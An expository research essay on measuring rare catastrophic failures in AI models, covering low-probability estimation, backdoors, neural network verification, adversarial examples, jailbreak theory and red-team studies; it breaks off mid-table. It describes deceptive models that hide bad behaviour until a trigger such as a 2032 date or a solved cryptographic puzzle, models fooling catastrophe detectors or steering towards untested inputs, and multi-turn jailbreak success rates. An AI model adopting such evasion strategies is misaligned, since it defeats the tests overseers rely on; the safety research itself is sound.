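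The estimate can be rough, but it must not miss the mechanism altogether. Christiano and colleagues describe a logical formula, found by Thomas Read, that shows how an estimate could miss it. The formula takes n true-or-false inputs and gives the same answer as a much simpler formula on all but one of the 2ⁿ possible combinations. With 128 inputs, the two disagree with probability 3 × 10⁻³⁹, as in the secret-string example. On random inputs, every step in the calculation receives each possible pattern of values at least one time in eight, so looking for a step that receives an unusual pattern won't reveal the exception. It becomes visible only after someone rewrites the formula in an equivalent form.

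*Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives a hypothetical example of how an estimate might find a deceptive model. The model silently works out the current year from its input, for instance from dates in newspaper articles, and behaves perfectly until it concludes that the year is 2032. Testers could change the dates on today's articles, but a capable model would probably notice other inconsistencies, such as the wrong president.

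Hilton suggests filling in such details at random. Suppose the model checks three of them, and a random choice has a one-in-100,000 chance of passing each check. If the checks are independent, all three pass with probability 10⁻¹⁵, so a billion tests a day would take about 2,700 years on average to produce a convincing article. But an algorithm that reads the weights might find three neurons that together cause the bad behaviour. It could estimate how often all three would activate without anyone writing an article that activates them. The developer could then train the model until that combination no longer caused a catastrophe.

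In 2032 itself, ordinary newspapers would get all three details right, and a catastrophe rate of 10⁻¹⁵ would jump to nearly 1 without an attacker. At Hilton's talk, an audience member asked why the probability on one distribution should represent behaviour on another when distribution shift is the main concern. Hilton replied that any adversarial training has the same problem, because testers always have to think of plausible situations, but he wasn't sure this was a good answer. Another questioner asked whether the probability mattered at all, or only the discovery that the model checks for 2032. Hilton described the estimation problem as a way to motivate algorithms that search a model for such structure. On that view, the estimate is useful mainly for leading the developer to the hidden condition, and much less for forecasting how often the model will fail.

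### Inputs that testers can't construct

The center's argument depends on the deceptive model sometimes mistaking a test for real use. A model waiting for the year 2032 can make this mistake because it has to infer the date from clues that testers can imitate. The center acknowledges that a model might instead wait for an input that it expects to see one day but that testers can't produce, such as the solution to a cryptographic puzzle.

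Suppose the puzzle is to split a published number into two secret prime factors of 1,024 bits each. Checking a proposed answer takes a single multiplication, so the model doesn't have to determine whether the input is genuine. Testers who can't solve the puzzle could only guess, and a random 1,024-bit number has about a 10⁻³⁰⁸ chance of being one of the factors. That chance is negligible next to the 10⁻⁴⁰ rate of accidental catastrophes, so even a very accurate estimate of the total rate couldn't distinguish the deceptive model from a benign one. Once someone publishes the factors, anyone can make the model fail by pasting them into a prompt.

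A model that waits for such a signal has to ignore every earlier opportunity and might be replaced before anyone solves the puzzle. That makes the strategy less attractive but doesn't rule it out.

Hilton points out that testers who suspect a particular puzzle could still define a distribution they can't sample from, such as all inputs whose hash begins with a long string of zeros. An algorithm that works from the weights might be able to estimate the catastrophe rate on those inputs. This doesn't help if nobody thinks of the right puzzle. It is even less likely to help with the center's other example, a model that relies on a prediction about the future based on obscure sociological principles, because the testers might not be able to describe the relevant inputs.

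The argument also fails if the model can choose catastrophic actions that the detector always misses, because the model's measured rate would then be no higher than a benign model's. A detector that misses most but not all catastrophes would still leave a wide gap between the two rates.

The center's default plan is to use a weaker, trusted AI system as the detector. That system would get extra time to examine each action, question the stronger model about it and run experiments. It would also flag anything it didn't understand as potentially catastrophic. This should catch more catastrophes but would produce more false alarms, which make deceptive and benign models harder to tell apart.

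### What could close the gap?

The center hopes to deal with inputs that testers can't construct by understanding future inputs "as well as the AI system" does. If a model has learned that a certain puzzle will probably be solved, the estimate should use that knowledge to give the solution a realistic probability. The center connects this to eliciting latent knowledge, its name for the problem of finding out what a model has learned when the model may not report it honestly.

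The knowledge might come from the training process. The center illustrates this with a model that acts catastrophically whenever its input satisfies a logical formula. Suppose the formula has 1,000 clauses, each of which holds for 7/8 of all inputs. If someone picked the formula at random, a reasonable estimate of the catastrophe rate is (7/8)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁻⁵⁸. If training selected the formula because some foreseeable input satisfies it, that estimate could be far too low. In that case, training must have used some information to select the formula, and the center hopes a second computation tracking training could recover that information.

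The theory of backdoors gives this idea some support. In Christiano and colleagues' obfuscated construction, a defender who had the secret key used to build the altered function could easily detect the trigger. A developer who trains a model can observe the whole process, unlike the bank that receives a finished loan model from a contractor. The other successful defence, training several new models and taking a vote, transfers less well to deceptive models. It relies on the trigger being chosen at random, but a deceptive model's trigger depends on its own reasoning, and the new models might become deceptive for the same reasons as the first.

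The Alignment Research Center is still far from a method that developers could use. Besides its results on networks with random weights, it has reported methods in *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* that compete with sampling on several random mathematical problems, such as estimating how many inputs satisfy a random logical formula. It has also made some progress on trained networks with two layers, and describes handling trained networks in general as "clearly essential" for practical use. One idea is to find a structured distribution that could plausibly have produced a trained model's weights as a random draw, so that methods for random networks would apply.

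A deployed assistant would be harder still, because it samples its words one after another and may also run other programs. Hilton agreed that a method that could handle all of this sounds "scarily ambitious".

Even if the center's conjecture about matching sampling is true, an estimator may not be able to find a backdoor unaided. Hilton notes that there may be no efficient way to tell whether a model contains one, so the estimator may need advice that points it out. The center hopes to extract this advice from the training run when the model is deceptive, but if an attacker planted the backdoor, the attacker may be the only one who has it.

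## Can anyone show that no catastrophic input exists?

For a simple enough network, the answer is yes. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, trained a small network to tell apart two spheres with the same centre, one of radius 1 and one of radius 1.3, in a space of 500 dimensions. They could rewrite its output as

α₁z₁² + α₂z₂² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀² − 1,

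where the z's are the coordinates of the input after a rotation and the α's depend on the learned weights. A negative output means "inner sphere" and a positive one means "outer sphere".

On the inner sphere the squared coordinates add up to 1, so if no α is above 1, the weighted sum can't exceed 1. On the outer sphere they add up to 1.69, so if no α is below 1/1.69, or about 0.59, the weighted sum can't fall below 1. Checking that all 500 α values are within these limits therefore proves that the network makes no mistake on any of the infinitely many points on the two spheres.

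With an unlimited supply of training examples, the network passed this check. With only a million examples, it made no mistakes on 20 million random test points, but most of its α's were outside the allowed range, so there were other inputs it would get wrong. The estimated probability of drawing one was too small for any test to detect (the paper gives 10⁻²⁰ in one place and 10⁻¹¹ in another). Gilmer and colleagues also started one network from a perfect solution and kept training it. Its average loss on test data kept falling, but after 1,000 steps a search could find mistakes.

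A proof like this one, that no input causes a failure, needs a formal property, a defined set of inputs, and an argument that covers every input in the set. Here the property is that each point gets the right label, the set is the two spheres, and the argument relies on the network's unusually simple form. All three are hard to obtain for a language model.

### Why absence is harder to prove than presence

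Proving that no catastrophic input exists is hard. The Alignment Research Center gives the example of a model that acts catastrophically whenever its input satisfies every clause of a logical formula. Deciding whether any input satisfies such a formula is the 3-SAT problem, which no known algorithm solves efficiently in every case.

The two answers also differ in how easy they are to confirm. If someone finds a catastrophic input, anyone can check it against the clauses in moments. The most direct way to prove that none exists is to check every input, and a formula with 200 variables has about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰ of them. Many formulas without a catastrophic input have much shorter proofs, but most computer scientists doubt that all of them do.

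Estimating the probability is far easier. Treating the 1,000 clauses as independent gave the earlier estimate of about 10⁻⁵⁸. The center shows how simple facts can improve such an estimate. Suppose one variable appears in 20 clauses and is never negated. Setting it to true satisfies all 20, which raises the estimate about sevenfold. Neither estimate is enough to determine whether a satisfying input exists. Random formulas with 200 variables and 1,000 clauses have about 160 satisfying inputs on average, but most of these formulas could have none if a few have an enormous number.

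The same is true of the center's network, which has an even chance of having exactly one catastrophic input among N. The estimate of 1/(2N) is right on average over many such networks but wrong for each one, since the true rate is either 0 or 1/N. Searching doesn't help much. Someone who has checked half of all the inputs and found nothing should lower their estimate of the chance that a catastrophic input exists from 1/2 to only 1/3.

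These examples are deliberately difficult, and developers don't have to build models that resemble them. They can train a network to be easy to verify, and a property that the network satisfies by a wide margin may have a short proof.

### What verifiers can prove in 2026

Programs that prove properties of neural networks mostly work by calculating bounds and splitting the problem into cases. Take a network with one input, x, between −1 and 1, and two units. The first unit outputs x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. The second outputs −x if x is negative and 0 otherwise. The network adds the two, and the property to prove is that the total never exceeds 1.5.

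Each unit's output is between 0 and 1, so the simplest upper bound on the total is 2, which is too high. The verifier then splits the range at zero. For negative x the first unit is always 0, and for positive x the second is always 0, so the total can't exceed 1 in either half. The two halves cover every input, so this proves the total never exceeds 1. A large network may need splits on many units, and each split can double the number of cases, so thirty splits can produce about a billion cases.

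Developers of these programs compete every year. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest with 13 tools and 3,618 tasks. Each task consists of a network, a formal description of a failure and a time limit. The tool has to prove that no allowed input leads to the failure, or produce one that does. A correct answer earns 10 points, running out of time earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses 150.

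| Network in the 2026 contest | Parameters | Input numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifier | 4,000 | 30 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 |
| Vision transformer | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 |
| VGGNet16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,000 |

Tools attempted networks of these sizes in the contest, but they may not have solved the tasks for every network. Llama-3.1-8B, one of the small language models in the repeated-sampling experiment, has about 100,000 times as many parameters as the vision transformer.

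The gap is in coverage as well as size. In a typical image task, the verifier takes one picture and checks whether small changes to its pixels can change the label. A successful proof covers only that picture's immediate neighbourhood. If an image has 3,072 values, each ranging from 0 to 255, and each may change by up to 8 in either direction, covering all possible images would take about 16³⁰⁷², or 10³⁷⁰⁰, such neighbourhoods. The aircraft network has only five inputs, so a verifier can cover wide ranges of each and come much closer to the proof of absence that the standard needs.

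The contest's one language task uses a network that takes 30 numbers as input. Some earlier step has to turn a sentence into those numbers, and the proof doesn't cover that step.

Nobody has a formula that defines a catastrophic answer from a chat assistant. A developer could try to prove that the catastrophe detector, C, gives C(M(x)) = 0 for every prompt, but the proof would cover only catastrophes that C recognises. Because the assistant samples its answers, the developer would also have to show that the total probability of catastrophic answers is below τ for every possible prompt, and there are far too many prompts to check one by one.

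A finished proof may describe a slightly different network from the one that runs, because many verification methods assume exact arithmetic while computers round their results. In earlier verification contests, judges could in principle have accepted both one tool's proof of a property and another tool's counterexample to it, if the counterexample violated the property only within the permitted rounding tolerance. Ladner and colleagues tightened the rule in 2026, but note that inputs extremely close to a boundary can still pass or fail depending on the numerical details.

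Some tools also report results without proving them. SobolBox can report that a property holds when its search finds no violation, and its developer calls such results "high-confidence but unsound".

### Do rare mistakes have to be close by?

Without a proof either way, a developer might look for a general reason to expect catastrophic inputs. One candidate is geometric. Gilmer and colleagues trained a more ordinary network, with two hidden layers of 1,000 units each, on the two spheres. It too made no mistakes on 20 million random points. They then moved random points along their spheres in whatever direction made the network's answers worse. On the inner sphere, the nearest mistakes they found were on average 0.18 from the starting points, while the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

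They also proved a theorem that applies to any classifier on this dataset. If it gets a fraction μ of the inner sphere wrong, the average distance from a random point to the nearest mistake is at most about

Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n,

where n is the number of dimensions and Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) is the number of standard deviations above the mean that leaves a fraction μ of a bell curve in the upper tail. The mistakes are farthest from everything else when they all sit together in a cap around one pole. But almost all of the surface of a high-dimensional sphere is near the equator, so even a cap with a tiny share of the surface reaches close to most points.

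In 500 dimensions, an error rate of 1% gives a distance of about 0.10, and an error rate of 10⁻¹² gives about 0.31. Cutting the error rate by a factor of ten billion only triples the distance.

*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) applies similar reasoning to images with Gaussian noise. Suppose a classifier gets a fraction μ of the noisy copies of an image wrong, and the noise has a standard deviation of σ in each value. Then at least half of the noisy copies are within σ × Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) of a mistake. If σ is 0.1 and μ is 1%, that distance is 0.23, while a noisy copy of a 3,072-value image is typically 5.54 from the original. At an error rate of 10⁻¹², the distance is still only 0.70.

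This theorem assumes that noise doesn't change an image's correct label, and it applies to distances from the noisy copies. For the original images, Ford and colleagues relied on experiments, in which the nearest mistakes they could find were usually about as far away as they would be if the boundary between right and wrong answers were flat.

The geometric results are weaker evidence for the existence claim than they may appear, because both theorems assume a positive error rate, which already implies that a bad input exists. The theorems add that bad inputs are close to most ordinary ones, and so may be easier to reach. They imply nothing if the error rate is zero, and the network that passed the 500-number check shows that high dimensions don't force a network to make mistakes. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) reaches a similarly conditional result, that nearly every point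 in a class is close to the class's boundary if the class takes up enough space.

Real data may also allow more robustness than a sphere does. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls the sphere result "a warning about geometry, not a proof that real-image robustness is impossible". For MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of mistakes that covered 1% of the data but was 6.59 away from a typical image. A network they trained had an error rate of 0.7%, and its mistakes were only 1.3 away. A network could therefore make just as many mistakes on MNIST with those mistakes much further from a typical image.

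*Constructing a provably adversarially-robust classifier from a high accuracy one* (2019) describes a way to make an accurate classifier provably robust. On the two spheres, the method's guarantee covers smaller changes than the best guarantee theoretically possible, and it still allows a chosen fraction of inputs to have mistakes nearby. That may be good enough for image recognition, but a catastrophe-only standard allows no such fraction.

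These results apply to language models only by analogy, because prompts aren't points on a sphere and swapping a word isn't a small amount of Gaussian noise. In an experiment by Angell and colleagues, harmless rewordings greatly raised the risk of a harmful answer. This suggests that something similar is true of language models, at least near requests that are already harmful.

### Can a prompt bring out any behaviour?

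The theorem from Wolf and colleagues mentioned earlier deals with language directly. They treat a model as a mixture of a badly behaved writer and a well-behaved one:

P(text) = α × P₋(text) + (1 − α) × P₊(text).

Here P₋ is the bad component and α is its share before anyone has written a prompt. A prompt changes the shares. If it contains sentences that P₋ would be much more likely to write than P₊, the model continues as though P₋ had probably written the text so far. The odds in favour of P₋ become

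[α / (1 − α)] × [P₋(prompt) / P₊(prompt)].

The theorem assumes that each further sentence from P₋ raises the logarithm of these odds by more than some fixed amount, β, on average. A prompt that brings the model's behaviour within ε of the bad component's (on a scale from −1 to 1) then needs at most about

[ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4] / β

sentences. Experiments with Meta's LLaMA models suggested values of β between 5 and 20. With β at 10 and ε at 0.01, a bad component with a share of 10⁻¹² needs about three and a half sentences. At 10⁻³⁰ it needs seven and a half. Generating 1,000 answers and keeping the best-behaved one would add less than one sentence.

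Nobody can extract the bad component from a real model, so the researchers trained a copy of Llama 2 13B to write disagreeable statements as a substitute. They gave its sentences to the original chat model, which began to behave badly after roughly three, about as many as the theory predicted. They also found that β was about five times lower in a version of the model without safety training. From this they conjecture that safety training may make bad behaviour rarer but easier to bring out with the right prompt.

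The crucial assumption is that the bad component stays bad, sentence after sentence, whatever the prompt. A positive probability of bad behaviour isn't enough. The earlier assistant, which has the same one-in-a-trillion risk on every query, doesn't meet the assumption because even a prompt full of catastrophic text leaves its risk unchanged.

Real language models imitate the text they are given, which makes the assumption plausible for personas and opinions. The assumption is less certain for a rare catastrophic action, because the experiments tested only mild behaviours and the score used in the theorem covers only the next sentence.

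*Mission Impossible* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. It gives a minimum probability that an attacker finds a prompt that produces harmful output, assuming the attacker can move the model's output some distance towards harmful answers. It also argues that training data contain so many harmful responses that no hand-made set of safe ones can match them. The theorem depends heavily on its assumption about the attacker, so it is of little help in deciding whether a particular model resists such movement.

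### Is absence the right demand?

A worst-case guarantee is useful because the developer doesn't have to predict what an attacker will do. Cryptographers often assume that an eavesdropper reads every message. They know this is usually false, but a method that is secure under that assumption is also secure against any weaker eavesdropper. Likewise, if a model has no catastrophic input and gives one fixed answer per prompt, a change in what users ask can't make it unsafe, so the developer doesn't need a limit on the density ratio. If the model samples its answers, the guarantee limits the risk to τ per query under any distribution of prompts.

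But a model can violate the guarantee because of an input that nobody could find. A model that fails only on one unknown 128-bit string violates it just as much as one that fails whenever someone says "please". A useless model can also satisfy the guarantee easily, for example by answering every prompt with the same refusal. Christiano's formulation addresses this second problem by requiring the agent to do as well as the best policy that never makes a catastrophic decision.

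The early critic of that model raised a more basic difficulty. If the environment can do anything a computer can do, and the oracle judges only the outcome, then for any outcome the oracle labels catastrophic, some environment produces it whatever the agent does. For example, a self-driving car can't avoid hitting a pedestrian in a world where the brakes never work. No policy can therefore meet the demand to be safe in every environment.

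The critic saw two ways to avoid this problem. One is to limit what the environment can do, and the other is to have the oracle judge the agent's actions as well as the outcome. The critic suspected that the second would amount to asking whether the agent could have known that its actions would cause something bad.

Christiano counts a transcript as catastrophic only if the system makes a very bad decision and its observations are plausible. A car with broken brakes is therefore blameless if it tried to stop. This avoids blaming a system for harm it couldn't prevent, but it makes the standard depend on someone's judgement of what is plausible. Road conditions put some limits on what a car can plausibly encounter. People can type anything into a public chatbot, so even a string of gibberish becomes a plausible input once users start sharing it. Verification also requires an exact set of inputs,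 and "plausible" doesn't define one.

Another way to weaken the requirement is to distinguish between a system that fails because it is confused and one that competently pursues the wrong goal. Christiano doubts that anyone can rule out confusion in the worst case and hopes to rule out only the competent pursuit of a wrong goal. Doing so would remove much of the danger from deceptive models, but it wouldn't satisfy a catastrophe-only standard on its own, because an attacker can exploit a confused system to cause a catastrophe.

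### Describing a bad input without producing it

Ordinary adversarial training works only on inputs that testers can produce. They can't write a convincing newspaper from 2032 or supply the factors of a number that nobody has factored. Relaxed adversarial training lets the adversary describe such an input instead of producing it. The adversary might specify a pattern of activity inside the model, such as the one that represents "the year is 2032", and ask what the model would do if that pattern occurred. If the model would do something catastrophic, the developer trains it to behave differently and the adversary tries again.

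The verifier's bounds in the two-unit example work the same way. The first bound of 2 allowed both units to output 1 at once, as if an adversary could set each unit by hand, although no value of x produces that result. If this adversary can't cause a failure, no real input can, because the adversary can produce any outputs that a real input can. Giving the adversary more freedom can therefore make a proof of absence much shorter. But the adversary may then succeed with outputs that no input could produce, as it did in that example until the verifier split the range.

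The Alignment Research Center suggests a statistical version of adversarial training. The adversary chooses the means and covariances of a Gaussian distribution over inputs to maximize the estimated catastrophe rate, and the developer then trains the model to lower it. The distribution can give some probability to catastrophic inputs that nobody has found, so the adversary never has to produce one. The center expects its methods for estimating small probabilities to supply the relaxations this training needs. If the training succeeds, the estimated rate will be low under the worst distribution the adversary found. That rate is an average-case quantity, so a low value doesn't prove that no catastrophic input exists.

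It is hard to decide how much freedom to give the adversary. Suppose a model computes one value twice, as in the center's two-layer counterexample, and would act catastrophically only if the copies differed. The model is harmless because the copies always match, but an adversary who can set each copy separately will report a catastrophe. Restricting the adversary to patterns that real inputs can produce removes these false alarms, but it also brings back the original problem of searching for an input. And a description helps only if somebody can connect it to the model's internals. To test for 2032, the adversary has to know which pattern of activity represents the year.

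## Can the chance that an attacker succeeds be measured instead?

For the model that fails only on one secret 128-bit string, neither the catastrophe rate nor the existence claim predicts what a particular attacker could do, because that depends on whether the attacker knows the string. The attacker success probability takes this into account. It is the highest chance of success that any attacker could have within a stated budget:

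p(b) = the largest value of Pr[A causes a catastrophe], over all attackers A with budget b.

The budget limits the attacker's time, computing power, queries and knowledge of the model. The probability comes from the attacker's random choices, the model's sampling, and any randomly chosen secret, such as the 128-bit string.

### Between the average and the worst case

If the budget is so tight that attackers can only send inputs drawn from D, p(b) becomes an average-case quantity. Every attacker then has the same probability of succeeding at least once in n independent queries, 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ, where r is the catastrophe rate. For a single query, this probability is r.

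If a model gives one fixed answer to each prompt, p(b) for an attacker with no limits settles the existence claim. Such an attacker can try every input, so p(b) is 1 if a catastrophic input exists and 0 if none does. If the model samples its answers, an attacker with unlimited queries can repeat any prompt until a catastrophic answer appears, so p(b) is informative only if the budget limits the number of queries. This limit serves the same purpose as the threshold τ in the existence claim.

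AXRP's *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, a podcast interview about the Redwood Research experiment on injurious sentences, includes an example that falls between these extremes. A model misbehaves whenever the SHA-256 hash of its input begins with 80 zero bits, and an attacker discovers this by reading the weights. About one input in 1.2 × 10²⁴ meets the condition. The attacker can hash inputs privately until one meets it, then send the model only that input. The table assumes a machine that computes 10¹² hashes per second.

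| Attacker | Chance of causing a catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Sends one random input | 8 × 10⁻²⁵ |
| Sends a billion random inputs | 8 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
| Knows the condition and has one machine for a year | About 1 in 38,000 |
| Knows the condition and has a million machines for a year | Almost certain |

The model is the same in every row, and so are its catastrophe rate on random inputs and the truth of the existence claim.

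### How cryptographers use a budget

Cryptographers have long defined security by the chance that an attacker succeeds. Every encrypted message has a key that unlocks it, and an attacker might guess that key on the first try, so calling a cipher secure means only that no feasible attacker is likely to find the key. A machine that tries 10¹² keys per second has a chance of about 10⁻¹⁹ of finding a given 128-bit key within a year. In the 1970s, the US government adopted a standard with 56-bit keys, and the same machine could try all of them in about 20 hours.

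The claim covers every attacker within the budget, including those using methods nobody has invented yet. Testing can't establish this, because p(b) is the maximum success rate over all those attackers, and one attacker's success rate is only a lower bound on it. Cryptographers therefore look for other evidence. For some schemes, they can prove that anyone who broke the scheme could also solve a problem that mathematicians have failed to solve efficiently. For others, they rely on decades of failed public attempts to break them.

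Developers of language models have neither kind of evidence. Nobody has shown that finding a catastrophic prompt for an ordinary trained model is as hard as a recognised mathematical problem, and public attempts to break published defences have mostly succeeded.

Models may also give attackers more feedback than ciphers do. Suppose that exactly one prompt of twenty tokens causes a catastrophe, as in the earlier example. Without feedback, an attacker would have about 5 × 10⁹³ prompts to try. If the replies showed how many tokens were right, the attacker could work out one position at a time, in fewer than a million attempts. A good cipher provides no such feedback, because a key that is almost right produces the same kind of gibberish as any other wrong key.

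The definition of p(b) also has a problem. Taken literally, "all attackers" includes a program that already contains the catastrophic prompt. This program needs only one query, so if such a prompt exists, p(b) would be 1 for nearly every budget and would be no different from the existence claim. Hash functions have the same problem. Two texts with the same SHA-256 hash must exist, because there are more texts than hashes. A program that prints such a pair must also exist, although nobody knows how to write it.

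Ciphers avoid the problem because the user picks a random key that the attacker's program can't contain. Nobody picks a model's catastrophic prompts at random, so the developer has to specify what attackers know. A small p(b) gives no assurance about an attacker who knows more than the developer assumed, such as one who has seen a working prompt that another user published.

### Estimating a red team's chance when it finds nothing

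A red team that finds no catastrophic input may still have had a small chance of finding one. The Alignment Research Center suggests treating the red team as a distribution over inputs. The catastrophe rate under this distribution is the red team's chance of success per attempt. An algorithm that can estimate very small rates could estimate that chance even if every attempt had failed.

Suppose an automated red team has a one-in-a-million chance of success per attempt. It has a 99.9% chance of finding nothing in 1,000 attempts. But if outsiders make 100,000 similar attempts after the model's release, they have almost a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. The developer could predict this risk by estimating the chance of success per attempt, but not from the red team's record of failures.

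The calculation requires a red team that an algorithm can analyse, such as a program that turns random numbers into prompts. It can't be done for human testers. If the program adapts to the model's replies, the calculation also has to include the model once for every reply, which makes it much larger.

The result also applies only to attackers who resemble the red team. The center warns that users may search for catastrophic inputs with more resources than the developer's testers had, and that people often jailbreak AI systems (get round their safeguards) shortly after release. It suggests that testers use other AI systems to modify training inputs or write catastrophic ones. This would make the red team more realistic, but the testers still couldn't produce inputs such as the solution to an unsolved cryptographic puzzle.

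Adding random noise to ordinary inputs is another way to cover attacks nobody has thought of. The noise has to reach beyond a finite list of prompts, because testers can't list a catastrophic prompt they can't find. If each token in a twenty-token prompt has a 10% chance of being replaced by a random one from a vocabulary of 48,262, every twenty-token prompt has some chance of appearing. But a catastrophic prompt that differs from the original in three places has a chance of only about 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁸, while an attacker who knows which three tokens to change, and what to change them to, can produce it every time.

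Adding more noise makes distant prompts more likely, until the distribution becomes the uniform one discussed earlier. The center warns that the catastrophic inputs in that uniform distribution might be unlike those people would meet in practice, so a developer could spend most of their effort on gibberish. The center still thinks making a model safer on random inputs might make it somewhat safer in real use.

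The statistical adversarial training mentioned earlier is more targeted. One process adjusts the distribution to make catastrophes more frequent, while another trains the model to make them rarer. In *Competing with sampling*, the Alignment Research Center calls this a fine starting point but an incomplete plan, partly because a capable model might learn to fool the catastrophe detector.

Optimisation doesn't guarantee realistic inputs either. The first process searches for distributions that raise the measured rate, but only within the family that the developer has given it. If no distribution in that family gives much weight to the inputs that real attackers will send, the final rate could be very low while the model remains easy to attack.

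### How long does it take people to find a failure?

Developers can also measure how much effort an attack takes. Because very low failure rates are hard to measure, Ziegler and colleagues proposed measuring the failure rate on examples that people wrote to cause failures, and how hard it is to find a new example that causes one. Their 2022 experiment tested both measures on the classifier meant to catch sentences describing injuries.

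The researchers trained the classifier against three kinds of attack in turn. First, contractors wrote descriptions of injury that the classifier missed, guided only by its score for each attempt. Next, the language model GPT-3 paraphrased these descriptions. Finally, contractors used a tool that highlighted which words most affected the score and suggested replacements. The contractors then attacked the original and final classifiers, with and without the tool.

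The retraining roughly doubled the time needed to find a failure, with or without the tool, but made no measurable difference on ordinary test data. The average of 44 minutes for the final classifier without the tool is the least certain of the four, with a 95% confidence interval of 31 to 67 minutes.

We can convert these times into rough success probabilities. If a contractor is equally likely to find a failure in any minute, and the average time to find one is T, the chance of finding one within time t is 1 − e^(−t/T).

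| Classifier and method of attack | Average time to a failure | Chance within 10 minutes | Chance within an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, without the tool | 20 minutes | 39% | 95% |
| Final, without the tool | 44 minutes | 20% | 74% |
| Original, with the tool | 13 minutes | 54% | 99% |
| Final, with the tool | 26 minutes | 32% | 90% |

The retraining makes a clear difference against an attacker who gives up after ten minutes, but hardly any against one who keeps going for a working day. On the same assumption, a one-in-a-million chance of success within an hour would require an average time to success of about a million hours, or 114 years.

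A better attacker would also need less time than the contractors did. Against the more robust classifiers, contractors tended to find borderline cases. The worst of ten examples against the final classifier only implied that a character's father had died. But when the researchers used the tool themselves, they found failures with direct injuries, partly because they used different search strategies. The attacker's budget should therefore include skill as well as time and tools.

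Practising on a related model could save an attacker time too. Examples that fooled the final classifier fooled earlier versions almost as often, which suggests that most of its weaknesses were there from the start. An attacker with an earlier version could have found many of the final classifier's failures before querying it.

In the AXRP interview, Daniel Ziegler, who led the work, called the results "a little bit disappointing". The team had hoped for much higher reliability, and he thought there were probably other kinds of attack against which the training had made little progress. He still thought both measurements were useful, because they correspond loosely to two strategies a deceptive model could use. Such a model might wait for clear evidence that it has been deployed, which adversarial testing tries to imitate. It might instead fail rarely and at random, in which case the failure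 rate on ordinary data is relevant.

The interviewer, Daniel Filan, suggested a third strategy, in which the model steers the world towards an input that nobody has tested and fails there. The model is then the attacker, so a limit on users' queries doesn't apply to it. Ziegler replied that such steering would already be unacceptable behaviour, so the oversight process should catch it at that point. His answer relies on the catastrophe detector rather than the tests.

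### Confidence bounds on whole conversations

Attackers can work up to a harmful request gradually, with questions that each look harmless. In *How Catastrophic Is Your LLM?*, Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) estimated the probability that such a conversation succeeds under four distributions of conversations. They measured probability because they thought a catastrophic conversation could be found for any language model, so asking whether one exists wouldn't help compare models.

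They started with 68 harmful goals, 28 involving chemical or biological weapons and 40 involving cybercrime. For each goal, they assembled 100 related but less harmful questions and linked those with similar meanings. In the simplest distribution, a program picks questions at random and puts a jailbreak prompt in front of each with 20% probability. In two others, the program follows links from question to question, either freely or along a path that has to end close to the harmful goal. In the fourth, the program tends to move closer to the goal after the model answers and away from it after the model refuses.

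For each goal and distribution, the researchers sampled 50 conversations and had GPT-4o judge whether any reply revealed the harmful information. They then calculated a 95% confidence interval for the probability of success. The table gives the median interval across the cybercrime goals for two of the six models they tested.

| How the program chose the questions | DeepSeek-R1 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
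|---|---|---|
| At random, some with a jailbreak prompt | 72.1–93.5% | 2.8–20.5% |
| Along a path of related questions | 47.2–75.3% | 12.3–37.1% |
| Along a path ending close to the goal | 54.3–81.3% | 19.5–46.7% |
| Along a path that adapts to refusals | 54.3–81.3% | 19.5–46.7% |

The most effective method against DeepSeek-R1 was the least effective against Claude Sonnet 4. Testing only random questions with jailbreak prompts would have made Claude Sonnet 4 look much safer than it was against the adaptive method. These models are no longer current, and many of the harms fall short of catastrophe, but the result shows how much an estimate can depend on the choice of attack.

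The two ends of each interval have different implications for p(b). The lower end also applies to stronger attackers. If a simple program succeeds at least 72% of the time, the best attacker with the same budget must do at least as well. This assumes that the judge is right and that the true probability lies within the interval. The upper end applies only to the distribution tested, because another attacker might do much better.

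Even for the tested distribution, 50 conversations are too few to establish a low upper limit on the chance of failure. For Amazon's Nova Premier, two of the four median intervals for cybercrime ran from 0 to 7.1%, the result this method gives when all 50 conversations are safe. Lowering the limit to one in a million would take about 3.7 million conversations without a failure. The adaptive program is also a weak stand-in for a human attacker, since it can only choose from prepared questions and follows one fixed rule.

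### Can anyone assign a probability to an opponent's choice?

A red team's success rate describes one way of attacking, but real attackers choose their methods and may change them when the defences change. Experts on terrorism have argued about whether a probability can describe such choices.

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the US Department of Homeland Security began to use probabilistic risk assessment, a method from nuclear engineering, to compare possible terrorist attacks. Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010), in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*, defended this approach. The formula they supported is

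risk = P(attack) × P(success if attacked) × harm from a successful attack.

They argued that every probability depends on what the analyst currently knows, and that this is as true of an attack as of an earthquake or an equipment failure. On this view, an expert who knows something about terrorists' aims and abilities can usefully judge what they will do, just as an engineer can judge how a valve will behave.

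Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, replied that attackers, unlike earthquakes, can respond to a risk assessment. Suppose experts rank five possible attacks by likelihood and the attacker sees the list. An attacker who expects strong defences against the top two and thinks the bottom two are unlikely to work will choose the third, so the attacks ranked most likely have no chance of happening. If the attacker instead trusts the experts and picks whichever attack they consider most likely to succeed, a list in random order would have predicted the attack just as well, because the attacker would have followed that list too.

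Suppose 90% of the people attacking an AI assistant disguise their requests as role-play and 10% write them in code. Role-play works on 0.2% of attempts and code on 0.1%. With the same effort, the developer can either cut the success rate of role-play to 0.01% or cut both rates to 0.05%.

| Developer's choice | Success rate if attackers keep their habits | Success rate if attackers all use the better method |
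|---|---|---|
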